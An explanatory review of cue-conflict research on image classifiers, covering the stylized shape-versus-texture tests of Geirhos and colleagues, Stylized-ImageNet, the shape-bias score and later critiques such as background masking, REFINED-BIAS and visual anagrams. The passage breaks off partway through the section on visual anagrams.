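# Shape, texture and colour: which cue do vision networks adopt when several predict the label?

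## What is a cue conflict, and what can it show about a network?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns each picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "cat", "bicycle" or "elephant". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts a network's millions of numerical weights until its outputs match the labels that people have attached to a large set of example pictures. The procedure checks only whether the outputs are correct, and there is usually more than one way to produce correct outputs. For example, a network could label many cat photographs correctly by relying on only the cat's outline, the texture of its fur or the colour of its coat.

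A cue is a property of an image, such as shape, texture or colour, that can predict the label. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, use "cue" for properties of the objects and "feature" for whatever the network has learned. The distinction is useful because a network can ignore a cue that is plainly visible in the image. A cue conflict tests which cues a network uses. The experimenter makes an image in which two cues point to different labels and records which label the network gives.

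### Three classes and a red square

Suppose every training image in class A shows a red triangle, every image in class B a blue square, and every image in class C a green ellipse. Colour and shape are redundant cues here, because each predicts the label equally well. A network could learn to classify by colour or by shape, and either rule would give the correct label for every training image and for any new image made the same way. Accuracy on such images therefore cannot show which rule the network learned.

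The colour rule puts a red square in class A, and the shape rule puts it in class B. Three colours and three shapes make nine combinations. The training set contains three of them, and the two rules disagree on the other six.

| | Triangle | Square | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | A by both rules | A by colour, B by shape | A by colour, C by shape |
| Blue | B by colour, A by shape | B by both rules | B by colour, C by shape |
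| Green | C by colour, A by shape | C by colour, B by shape | C by both rules |

The six disputed cells contain the conflict images. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) formalises this design with coloured triangles, squares and ellipses.

Neither answer to the red square is a mistake, because the training set doesn't determine which class a red square belongs to. A complete rule for this small world assigns a label to each of the nine combinations of shape and colour. The training set fixes three of those labels and leaves three options for each of the other six, so 3^6 = 729 different rules fit the training data perfectly. Two of them are the pure colour rule and the pure shape rule. Another 62 follow colour for some of the six combinations and shape for the others. The remaining 665 give at least one combination a label that neither cue supports,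 such as putting the red square in class C with the ellipses.

Something besides the data must therefore determine the rule, and this is called inductive bias. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict consistency with the training examples. A learner without any such basis could not label the red square at all, so bias in this sense is not a flaw. In a neural network, it may come from the architecture, the training procedure, or how easily the first layers can extract one cue compared with another.

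A network's answer to a single red square is weak evidence of which cue it follows. A network that answers "A" to anything unfamiliar would appear to follow colour on the red square and shape on the blue triangle. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), which builds conflict images for models that handle both pictures and text, guards against this by making every class appear equally often in every cue. It counts a preference only when a model's answers repeatedly match the same cue.

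### Photographs and built sets

Researchers have done this in two ways. The first is to show conflict images to a network already trained on natural photographs. The photographs usually come from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes. For years the standard networks were convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Most of the studies include a 50-layer CNN called ResNet-50. Vision transformers (ViTs) cut the picture into patches and pass information between every pair of patches.

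ImageNet has no photographs of cats with elephant skin, so for this design the experimenter has to create the conflict. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface statistics of another to produce a stylized image. An older device is the Navon figure, named after the psychologist David Navon, which is a large letter made up of small copies of a different letter. The large letter stands for shape and the small ones for texture, and the two differ only in scale.

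When a network is trained on photographs, nobody knows how well each cue predicted the label. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, call ImageNet's statistics in this respect "unknown and uncontrolled". For example, ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, and Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that a network may need texture to tell apart breeds of similar shape. A network that follows texture in a cue conflict may therefore have learned that texture was the better predictor in its training photographs. The result does not show that the network would favour texture if both cues predicted the label equally well.

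In the second design, the experimenter sets the correlations before training. Hermann and Lampinen made 100 images of each combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, for a total of 100,000. From these they picked training sets with a chosen match probability, the chance that one cue agrees with another. Suppose triangles are assigned the colour red. At a match probability of 0.5, half of the triangles are red and the rest take their colour at random from the other nine. At 0.1, colour and shape are unrelated, because with ten colours a triangle would be red one time in ten by chance. At 1, every triangle is red, and if shape also determines the label, the two cues are redundant, as in the three-class example.

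When cues are redundant, each predicts the label equally well, so a network that follows colour cannot be doing so because colour was more reliable. The preference must come from the learner or from how the experimenter drew the cues, since a faint texture is harder to detect than a solid block of red. An image of a single patterned shape is also much simpler than a street scene, so applying the result to real scenes requires further argument.

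### The shape-bias score

Most results from the first design come as a single number, the shape-bias score. A network trained on ImageNet gives each conflict image a probability for each of its 1,000 classes. The experimenter adds these up within 16 broad categories, such as cat, elephant, clock and truck, and takes the category with the highest total as the answer. The answer can match the image's shape label, its texture label, or neither. The score is then

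shape-bias score = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith score a network by the number of shape answers it gives as a share of its shape and texture answers combined. They call the network shape-biased if the score is above 50% and texture-biased if it is below 50%. Their ordinary ResNet-50 gave the shape label for 11.7% of the conflict images, the texture label for 48.4% and neither for the remaining 39.9%. Its score is therefore 11.7 ÷ (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%.

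The 19.5% score leaves out the 399 images, two in five, on which the network gave an answer that fits neither cue. Of all the images, the network classified fewer than one in eight by shape. A program that guessed at random among the 16 categories would match each label about 6% of the time and miss both on seven images out of eight, yet it would get a balanced score of 50%.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, make the same criticism with a more extreme example. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score can also mislead when comparing results over time. If the ResNet-50 above gained no shape answers but its texture answers fell from 484 to 200, its score would rise from 19.5% to 36.9%. It therefore matters that a study report both raw percentages alongside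 the score, as Hermann and colleagues do. The averaging method matters too. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) calculates a score for each category and generally reports the median, which need not equal the score for all images taken together.

### Preference, reliance and encoding

The cue-conflict method comes from the study of human perception, where experimenters tend to keep the conflict small. According to the leading theory, a person who both sees and feels a block judges its height by a weighted average of the two senses, giving more weight to the more reliable one. If the experimenter secretly adds 4 millimetres to the seen height and the person's estimate rises by 3 millimetres, vision has a weight of about three quarters. Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, repeats the advice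 to keep the added difference below about twice the smallest difference a person can notice, because people may disregard one of the cues altogether when the gap is larger. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes this small-conflict method applied to AI models.

A cat with elephant skin is far from that limit. No category lies halfway between cat and elephant, so the network's answer can match only one of the cues. The answer shows which cue the network followed, but not how much the other cue normally contributes.

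A network can prefer texture in every cue conflict and still depend on shape for its accuracy. Suppose a toy network gives three points to the category that the texture suggests and two to the category that the shape suggests, then outputs the category with the higher total. For the cat with elephant skin, elephant gets three points and cat gets two, so texture wins, as it does in every conflict. Now suppose that in half of a set of ordinary photographs, the animal is too far away for its fur to show. If the texture is blurred in all of them, the network still gets every one right, because the correct category still gets two points from shape. If the shape is destroyed instead, the network can only guess on the distant half.

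Preference is the cue a network follows when cues disagree. Reliance is how far its accuracy on ordinary images depends on a cue. Researchers usually measure reliance by cue suppression, which means weakening one cue and recording how much accuracy the network loses. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found that a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy after they smoothed away surface texture, but only 28% after they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. That looks like the toy network's pattern, though shuffling may simply damage a picture more than smoothing does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. When they matched the estimated damage, using blur against texture and warping against shape,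 all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from the blur. Reliance is no easier to measure than preference. Some authors have begun to distinguish the two in their claims. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, describes its cue-conflict result as a shift of preference towards shape, not as reduced reliance on texture.

A third question is whether the network encodes a cue, meaning that information about the cue is present inside the network, whether or not the network uses it. The common tool for testing this is the linear probe, described in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). The experimenter freezes the network, records one layer's activations (its output numbers) for many images, and trains a separate classifier to predict, say, shape from them. This classifier, the probe, can only compute weighted sums of the activations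 and pick the class with the largest sum. Its accuracy is called the cue's decodability at that layer.

A network can encode one cue better but follow the other in its answers. Hermann and colleagues tested AlexNet, an early CNN, on stylized images, and its answers matched the texture label on 32.1% of them and the shape label on 19.3%. Yet a probe could identify the shape from AlexNet's convolutional layers with 77.9% accuracy and the texture with only 65.6%, where guessing would give 6.25%. The probe was trained on stylized images and AlexNet was not, so the 77.9% and 19.3% are not directly comparable. Still, the probe's accuracy shows that the layers contained shape information, most of which was not reflected in AlexNet's answers. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, criticise tests of the final output because they can miss such information. They compared activations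 for pairs of images that share only a shape or only a texture, and estimated that 349 of the 2,048 dimensions in the last stage of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 encode shape and 692 encode texture.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns against treating such counts as a measure of what the network uses, because a layer may carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. How strongly a layer encodes a fact also doesn't show how much that fact matters to the network's behaviour. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two facts about a string of 32 binary digits, each with its own output. The easy fact was the value of one particular digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits added up to an odd number. The networks learned to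 compute both perfectly on new strings, so both facts mattered equally to their behaviour. But the easy fact accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer, and anyone who judged by the activations alone might have missed the hard one.

An experimenter has to intervene to show that a network uses the information it encodes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information inside the network and checking whether later computations change as expected. If someone erased the shape information from AlexNet's convolutional layers and its answers stayed the same, the 77.9% would reflect information that the network carries but does not use.

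## What did the first tests with stylized images find?

In the mid-2010s, the common account was that image networks recognise objects by shape. In this account, early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. Geirhos and colleagues call this the shape hypothesis. They made their stylized images to test it against the texture hypothesis, which holds that networks rely more on surface patterns than on an object's overall form. Earlier work supported the texture hypothesis by showing that networks could recognise many objects even when the images didn't preserve their overall form.

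### Recognition without overall shape

One of these findings came from an attempt to generate textures by computer. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) wanted to turn a sample of a texture, such as gravel, into new pictures of the same texture. They needed a description that leaves out where things are, since gravel has the same texture when its stones change places. They took this description from VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN trained to recognise objects.

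Each filter in a CNN layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responds at each position in the picture. The layer's Gram matrix has one entry for every pair of filters:

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik × F_jk

Here F_ik is the response of filter i at position k, and the sum runs over all positions. Suppose one filter responds to stripes and another to orange, and a picture has four positions. If both filters give the responses 1, 0, 1, 0, their entry in the Gram matrix is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. If the orange filter gives 0, 1, 0, 1 instead, the entry is 0, because the stripes are never orange. Shuffling the four positions changes neither result, so the Gram matrix records which features occur together but not where they occur.

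Gatys and colleagues generated textures by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the Gram matrices matched those of the sample. When the sample was an ordinary photograph, the result kept small pieces of it intact but lost their arrangement. They also trained a linear classifier to name the object in ImageNet pictures from a Gram matrix alone. With the matrix from VGG-19's last pooling layer, the right class was among the classifier's five best guesses for 87.7% of the pictures (its top-5 accuracy), compared with 88.6% for the complete network. So recognition hardly needed the positions of the features in that layer. But a feature so late in VGG-19 can respond to nearly the whole picture, and might itself represent a large shape.

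Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a network that cannot use large shapes because it processes each small patch of an image separately. It is a ResNet-50 with many of its 3×3 filters replaced by 1×1 filters, so that information cannot spread far across the image. BagNet computes the evidence for each class in every patch, then averages over the patches. A picture of five loose wheels would therefore give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle does. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the image's area, BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% on ImageNet. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it still matched AlexNet, at 80.5%.

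Small patches are thus enough for most of ImageNet, but ordinary networks might still use more than that. Brendel and Bethge found that the accuracy of VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when they scrambled the pictures with the texture method, which makes them much harder for people to recognise. Deeper networks combined information from distant parts of the picture more than VGG-16 did, and the scrambling method does not work on ResNets. A patch can also contain more than surface pattern. BagNet recognised flamingos by their beaks, which are small shapes, and the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it.

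Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tried to separate such small shapes from overall form. They took six black silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised, meaning that the right label was among its top five. When they rearranged the parts of each silhouette, VGG-19 still recognised five of the six, although the average probability it gave the right label fell by more than half. People who saw the rearranged shapes for one second named only 28% of them. The researchers then kept the overall form of the silhouettes but gave them sawtooth outlines. VGG-19 recognised none of these, while people named 92%. Six pictures are a small sample, but the contrast with people is large. Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks use local pieces of contour and have no access to an object's overall shape.

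They also ran a cue-conflict test, in which they filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of a different object. VGG-19 gave the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's label on 23 images and a lower one on 17. Texture won on 17 of the 20 animal silhouettes, while shape won on 14 of the 20 man-made objects. One explanation they offer is that a sofa may come in any fabric, while a leopard's fur varies little between leopards and its outline changes with every pose. However, both probabilities were low on most images. The network's first choice was the shape label on five images, the texture label on four, and neither on the other 31.

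### How style transfer works

A filled silhouette loses the contours inside the object, such as the edge of a cat's foreleg against its chest. Geirhos and colleagues count these contours as part of shape, and style transfer can preserve them. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge introduced the technique in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015). The conflict images use the later version of the technique, from their *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016).

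To paint a cat with elephant skin, the program first passes the cat photograph through VGG-19 and stores the feature maps of one fairly late layer. Call these P. It then passes the picture of elephant skin through the same network and stores the Gram matrices of five layers, from the first block of the network to the last. Call these A. Next it takes an image of random noise and computes the noise image's own feature maps F and Gram matrices G in the same layers. Two numbers measure how far the noise is from what the experimenter wants:

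content loss = ½ Σ_ij (F_ij − P_ij)²

style loss = Σ_l w_l × 1/(4 N_l² M_l²) × Σ_ij (G_ij − A_ij)²

The style loss adds up the mismatch over the five layers l. N_l is the number of filters in a layer, M_l is the number of positions in each feature map, and each weight w_l is one fifth. The content loss compares responses position by position, so a low value requires cat-like features where the cat's features were. The style loss compares only Gram matrices, so a low value requires the right mixture of local features anywhere in the picture. The program minimises a weighted sum:

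total loss = α × content loss + β × style loss

The style transfer algorithm calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the total loss, then adjusts all the pixels to lower the loss. It repeats these steps many times, keeping VGG-19's weights fixed, until the initial noise becomes an image of a cat with elephant skin.

Usually no image satisfies both requirements perfectly, and the ratio α/β sets the compromise. In an example by Gatys and colleagues, a ratio of 1 to 10,000 left hardly anything of the photograph, while a ratio of 1 to 10 left the photograph clear and the style weak. The experimenter therefore partly controls how strongly each cue shows in a stylized image. The style picture also supplies the colour, so a "texture answer" in these tests combines texture and colour. A network that calls the grey cat an elephant may be responding to the wrinkles, the grey or both.

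### The 1,280 images

Geirhos and colleagues posted their study online in November 2018 and presented it at a machine-learning conference in 2019. It uses 16 everyday categories: five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six other objects (chair, oven, clock, bottle, knife and keyboard). They collected 160 colour photographs of single objects on a white background for shapes, ten per category, and 48 pictures for textures, three per category. Animal textures were close-ups of skin or fur. A bottle has no such characteristic surface, so for man-made objects they often used pictures of many of the same object side by side.

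The researchers replaced any source picture that at least one of the study's four networks misclassified. Without this rule, a network that answered "cat" for the cat with elephant skin might have done so because it did not recognise elephant skin.

Pairing 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories gives 256 combinations, and the researchers made five stylized images for each, 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same category, such as a bicycle shape with bicycle texture. The analysis excludes those, leaving 1,200 images in which shape and texture conflict.

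The 16 categories come from an earlier study, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), which also describes how to convert a network's answers from ImageNet's 1,000 classes into these categories. WordNet, a database that groups things into broader kinds, assigns "tabby cat" to cat and "German shepherd" to dog. The experimenter discards classes outside the 16 categories, then adds up the probabilities within each category. The network's answer is therefore always one of the 16, even if it assigned most of the probability to a discarded class.

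*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) counts 227 ImageNet classes in the 16 categories and averages the class probabilities within each category instead of summing them, which can change the network's answer. If a network spread its probability evenly over all 227 classes, summing would give "dog" because ImageNet has so many breeds, while averaging would give a 16-way tie.

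Four control sets contained no conflict between cues: greyscale copies, black silhouettes and edge drawings made from the 160 object photographs, and the 48 texture pictures on their own. People and networks recognised almost all the original photographs and textures. They did equally well on the greyscale copies, so neither needed colour for these objects. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider on edge drawings.

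That gap fits the texture hypothesis, but Geirhos and colleagues point to another possible cause. The networks had trained on photographs, not line drawings, and networks tend to fail on unfamiliar kinds of images whichever cue they use. A stylized image has texture throughout and looks more like a photograph, so the researchers gave the cue-conflict test more weight.

### How people and networks answered

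Ten people saw all 1,280 stylized images in a laboratory. In each trial, the person looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds, then saw the image for 200 and a patch of visual noise for another 200. The noise was meant to limit feedback within the visual system, since the networks process an image in a single forward pass. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. People were asked to "click on the object category that you see" and told that no answer was right or wrong. The instructions did not mention shape or texture.

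| | Shape-bias score |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People and networks were on opposite sides of 50%, though AlexNet was fairly close to it. These scores exclude answers that match neither cue, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images were hard for both people and networks.

The researchers checked whether the human result depended on the instructions. Another ten people, told to ignore texture and report the shape, answered almost exactly like the first group. A third group of ten, told to ignore shape and report the texture, still often reported the shape. Their median response took 942 milliseconds, compared with 828 under neutral instructions. People apparently find it hard to ignore shape even when they try.

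Another check used silhouettes filled with texture, much like those of Baker and colleagues, instead of style transfer. The 32 participants again favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker than before. Together with the 23-to-17 split that Baker and colleagues found, this suggests that the size of the preference depends on how experimenters put shape and texture in conflict. Geirhos and colleagues considered the filled silhouettes harder to interpret because they separate texture from shape less cleanly. Later critics have objected to the stylized images, the score and the 16-icon response screen.

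The preference for texture extended beyond the four networks and beyond ImageNet. It also appeared in a much deeper network (ResNet-152), a very wide one, a very compact one, and a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

### Stylized-ImageNet

If small patches are enough to classify ImageNet, training may not push a network to learn anything more. Geirhos and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the training pictures. To make Stylized-ImageNet, they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434, and kept the original label. One lemur might have the brushwork of a seascape and the next that of a portrait, so the painted texture carries no information about the class, but the outlines mostly survive.

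The repainting used AdaIN, a faster style-transfer method, because the step-by-step procedure would have taken far too long for more than a million pictures. Using AdaIN also meant that the training images and the conflict images came from different methods, so a network could not raise its shape-bias score just by getting used to the traces that one method leaves.

The researchers trained BagNets on the new set to test whether local patterns still predicted the label. The table shows top-5 accuracy; random guessing would score 0.5%.

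| | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on Stylized-ImageNet, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

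With nine-pixel patches, accuracy fell from 70.0% on ordinary pictures to 10.0% on repainted ones. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a clear sign that Stylized-ImageNet removes local texture cues and forces a network to combine information over longer distances. The removal is incomplete, since accuracy on repainted pictures with 33-pixel patches was 48.9%, almost a hundred times chance. Small pieces of contour probably survive the repainting. In the ResNet-50 row, the network trained on repainted pictures also did well on photographs, but the one trained on photographs did poorly on repainted pictures.

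On the conflict images, the ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape-bias score of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary ImageNet. Its training had even started from weights already fitted to ordinary ImageNet. AlexNet and VGG-16 also shifted towards shape.

### Accuracy, object detection and damaged images

The researchers then compared four versions of ResNet-50 on practical tasks. They trained one on ImageNet, one on Stylized-ImageNet and one on both together. They trained the fourth, Shape-ResNet, on both and then again on ImageNet alone.

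In object detection, a program has to name each object and draw a box around it. Each version of ResNet-50 was the image-processing part of a standard detector, which was tested on two collections of photographs, Pascal VOC and MS COCO. The detection score counts a box as correct if it overlaps enough with the true one. The last column is an average error over 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, so lower is better.

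| Training | ImageNet accuracy (first guess) | Detection, Pascal VOC | Detection, MS COCO | Error on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 70.7 | 52.3 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18% | 70.6 | 51.9 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59% | 74.0 | 53.8 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet (Shape-ResNet) | 76.72% | 75.1 | 55.2 | 73.8 |

Shape-ResNet was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network and clearly better at object detection. Geirhos and colleagues had expected shape to help with detection, because the box a detector draws follows the object's outline. Joint training gave the lowest error on damaged images. It improved on the ordinary network for 13 of the 15 kinds of damage, none of which had appeared in training.

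In separate tests, the researchers distorted photographs by increasing amounts and compared the networks with people. The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet came close to human performance and tolerated every distortion better than the ordinary network, except blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest this is because paintings contain many sharp edges and the network had come to depend on them.

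They concluded that a shape-based representation is more robust, because noise, rain and snow easily disturb local texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable. They explained the robustness of human vision the same way. Their results only partly support this conclusion. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet alone, which had the 81% shape-bias score, was no better than the ordinary network at detection. Its average error on damaged images was slightly higher, because large losses on blur, brightness and compression outweighed its gains on noise. The two networks trained on both kinds of picture improved most clearly, so the gains may come from the variety of the training images and not from a preference for shape. Shape-ResNet had also trained for longer than the ordinary network. Researchers came to dispute whether shape bias itself makes a network robust, and later studies, including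 one by Hermann and colleagues, tried other ways of altering the training images.

Since the same ResNet-50 could learn to follow shape, Geirhos and colleagues also concluded that the texture bias is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". They compared the bias to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest adequate explanation: "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?"

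The experiment shows that ResNet-50's architecture allows it to classify by shape, but leaves open whether the architecture also contributes to the preference for texture. In Stylized-ImageNet, texture does not predict the label, so any network that learns the task must use something else, even if it would have chosen texture when both cues predicted the label equally well. ImageNet doesn't settle the question either, because nobody knows how well each cue predicts the label there. If texture is "sufficient", that explains why a network can rely on texture alone. But if shape was also sufficient, it doesn't explain why the network learned texture instead of shape.

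## Do the stylized tests measure how much a network relies on shape?

The main evidence that ResNet-50 learned texture is its shape-bias score of about 20% on the stylized images. Several groups have argued that this score comes partly from how Geirhos and colleagues made the images and counted the answers. Some of them built other tests, on which the same architecture gets quite different results.

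### Shapes inside the texture cue

Many of the texture pictures for man-made objects showed crowds of the object, such as many bottles together. Geirhos and colleagues accepted this because a crowd of bottles looks much the same across the picture and so meets their definition of texture, although each bottle has a shape. Style transfer copies fragments of these bottles into the conflict image. A network that answers "bottle" may have recognised the shape of a bottle's neck, but the test counts the answer as texture. Burgert and colleagues give the example of a boat combined with a chair texture, in which pieces of the chairs' outlines remain visible.

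To look for this leak, Kim and colleagues ranked the categories by how often networks recognised each cue in the stylized images, then compared the rankings with those for plain silhouettes and edge drawings. If style transfer separated the cues cleanly, the shape ranking should match both kinds of drawing and the texture ranking should match neither. Instead, the shape ranking matched the edge drawings but not the silhouettes, and the texture ranking also correlated with the drawings. This suggests a leak, but categories that are easy to recognise in any form would produce some correlation even without one.

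### Texture in the background

Style transfer repaints the whole picture, so the background behind the cat gets the elephant-skin texture too. ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps over all positions before the classification layer. Every part of the background can therefore add evidence for "elephant", while only the region containing the cat can add evidence for "cat".

In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) tested how much the background matters by fading everything outside the object to white, in steps, in the 1,200 conflict images. They also replaced the 16-way classification with a procedure from child psychology. A child sees an unfamiliar object with an invented name, such as "dax", and decides which of two other objects is also a dax, one with the same shape or one with the same texture. For a network,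 they recorded the activations of the second-to-last layer for all three images. They counted a shape choice if the activations for the first object were closer to those for the shape match than to those for the texture match. This method discards no answers, and a score of 50% means no preference.

An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 gave the shape label in only 2% of trials with the full background, but in slightly more than half with a white background. Every network tested gave the shape label more often as the background faded, and most ended up well above 50%.

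Some of this shape preference came from the procedure. The shape match used the same source photograph as the first object, in the same position, so the two outlines overlapped exactly. Even a ResNet-50 with random, untrained weights favoured shape. The researchers therefore shrank the objects and moved them to random positions, and all the networks still favoured shape. With unfamiliar shapes and textures the preference was weaker, and some networks favoured texture when the objects were large. The effect of the background does not depend on the new procedure, because Tartaglini and colleagues found a very similar pattern when they classified the faded images in the original way.

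*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) repeated the masking with 86 networks, using a version of the shape-bias score that corrects for how well each network recognises shapes. Whitening the background raised scores substantially across the range, and for ordinary networks it raised them about as much as training on stylized images did. Because whitening leaves the network unchanged, a higher score need not mean that a network recognises shape better.

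But people saw the same textured backgrounds and still gave the shape label in 95.9% of the answers that matched either shape or texture. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have trouble separating the object from its background. If so, the stylized test did find a real difference between people and networks, but it may lie in how well they pick out the object rather than in how they weigh its shape against its texture.

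The filled silhouettes in the earlier studies also had white backgrounds, yet networks leaned towards texture on those. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the difference to what is inside the outline. The filling erases the object's inner contours and may also add recognisable parts of the other object, while their own masked images keep the contours that style transfer preserved.

### Cues that are hard to see

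The original selection rule ensured that networks recognised each source picture, but not that both cues remained visible after blending. Kim and colleagues show a keyboard whose shape is no longer recognisable under an elephant-skin texture, and a bear completely hidden by a clock texture. When one cue is invisible, an answer that follows the other is not evidence of a preference.

Twenty-two people tried to name both the shape and the texture in stylized images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

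The low texture recognition rates may not be entirely due to flaws in the images. In the original study, people told to report the texture still often reported the shape, so the shape may keep a person from recognising a clearly visible texture. Recognition rates alone cannot show whether the experimenter drew a cue badly or the viewer is poor at using it.

### Counting only 16 categories

The original scoring discards classes outside the 16 categories, so it can credit a network with an answer it did not rank first. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second for an image with a cat's shape, the scoring records a shape answer.

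Kim and colleagues compared this with scoring over all 1,000 classes. For CNNs on average, restricting the classes to 16 raised the share of correct shape answers from 4% to 20% and of correct texture answers from 21% to 30%. The raw percentages depend heavily on the scoring, but for an ordinary ResNet-50, texture's share of the shape and texture answers hardly changes. It is about 81% or 82% with all classes and 78% with 16, so this objection alone does not overturn the original finding.

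### Showing each cue on its own

Kim and colleagues made REFINED-BIAS, a new set of 6,000 test images in 20 classes, to avoid these problems. Each image shows only one cue. For the ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as the hourglass and the clock, they isolated the object, blurred its surface and drew its contours in white on black. For the ten with a distinctive surface, such as the strawberry, the cheetah and brain coral, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them so that the outline disappeared.

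They score a network by where the correct label comes in its ranking of all the classes. If the correct label for image i has rank r_i, then over N images:

sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ_i 1/r_i

A correct first choice earns 1, a correct second choice 0.5 and a correct hundredth choice 0.01. The researchers calculate this separately for the shape images and the texture images, then combine the two:

texture preference = texture sensitivity ÷ (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

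The new images are much easier for people. The 66 participants named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, with kappa values of 0.98 and 0.80. On this set, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the stylized images. It recognised shapes and textures about equally well, with sensitivities of 0.56 and 0.57.

Reporting the two sensitivities separately also shows how a ratio can mislead. One of the ResNet-50s had undergone adversarial training, in which each training image carries a small change calculated to cause a mistake. With the largest changes, the network's shape-bias score on the stylized images was 74%, compared with 22% for the ordinary network. Yet its sensitivity on the clean shape images was 0.43, lower than the ordinary network's. When the researchers stored networks' numbers with less and less precision, accuracy and sensitivity to both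 cues also fell, but the shape-bias score rose.

No image in the new set contains a conflict between shape and texture, so ResNet-50's texture preference of 0.49 does not imply that it would classify by shape in half of all conflicts. The earlier toy network, which gives texture three points and shape two, would classify every image correctly if each contained only one cue. It would therefore score exactly 0.5, even though it follows texture in every conflict.

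The result also depends on the choice of classes. Kim and colleagues picked classes that are easy to recognise by one cue, partly so that CNNs could recognise the line drawings. Balancing the difficulty in this way pushes a typical CNN's result towards 0.5. The result compares how well a network recognises drawings of hourglasses with how well it recognises patches of strawberry, so other classes could change it.

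To validate the set, the researchers tested 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways. They expected four families of training methods to increase shape preference and adversarial training to have no effect. The new set produced exactly this pattern, while the stylized set produced only part of it. But the expected pattern was an assumption about what training does, so matching it is weak evidence that a test is correct. When they repeated the analysis on classes without such distinctive cues, none of the four expected increases was statistically significant.

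### Visual anagrams

Most of these tests treat shape as whatever remains when texture is removed. Doshi and colleagues tested more narrowly whether a network can use the arrangement of an object's parts. They made both images in each pair from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. Because the pieces are the same, a network cannot tell the two images apart just by counting local patterns.

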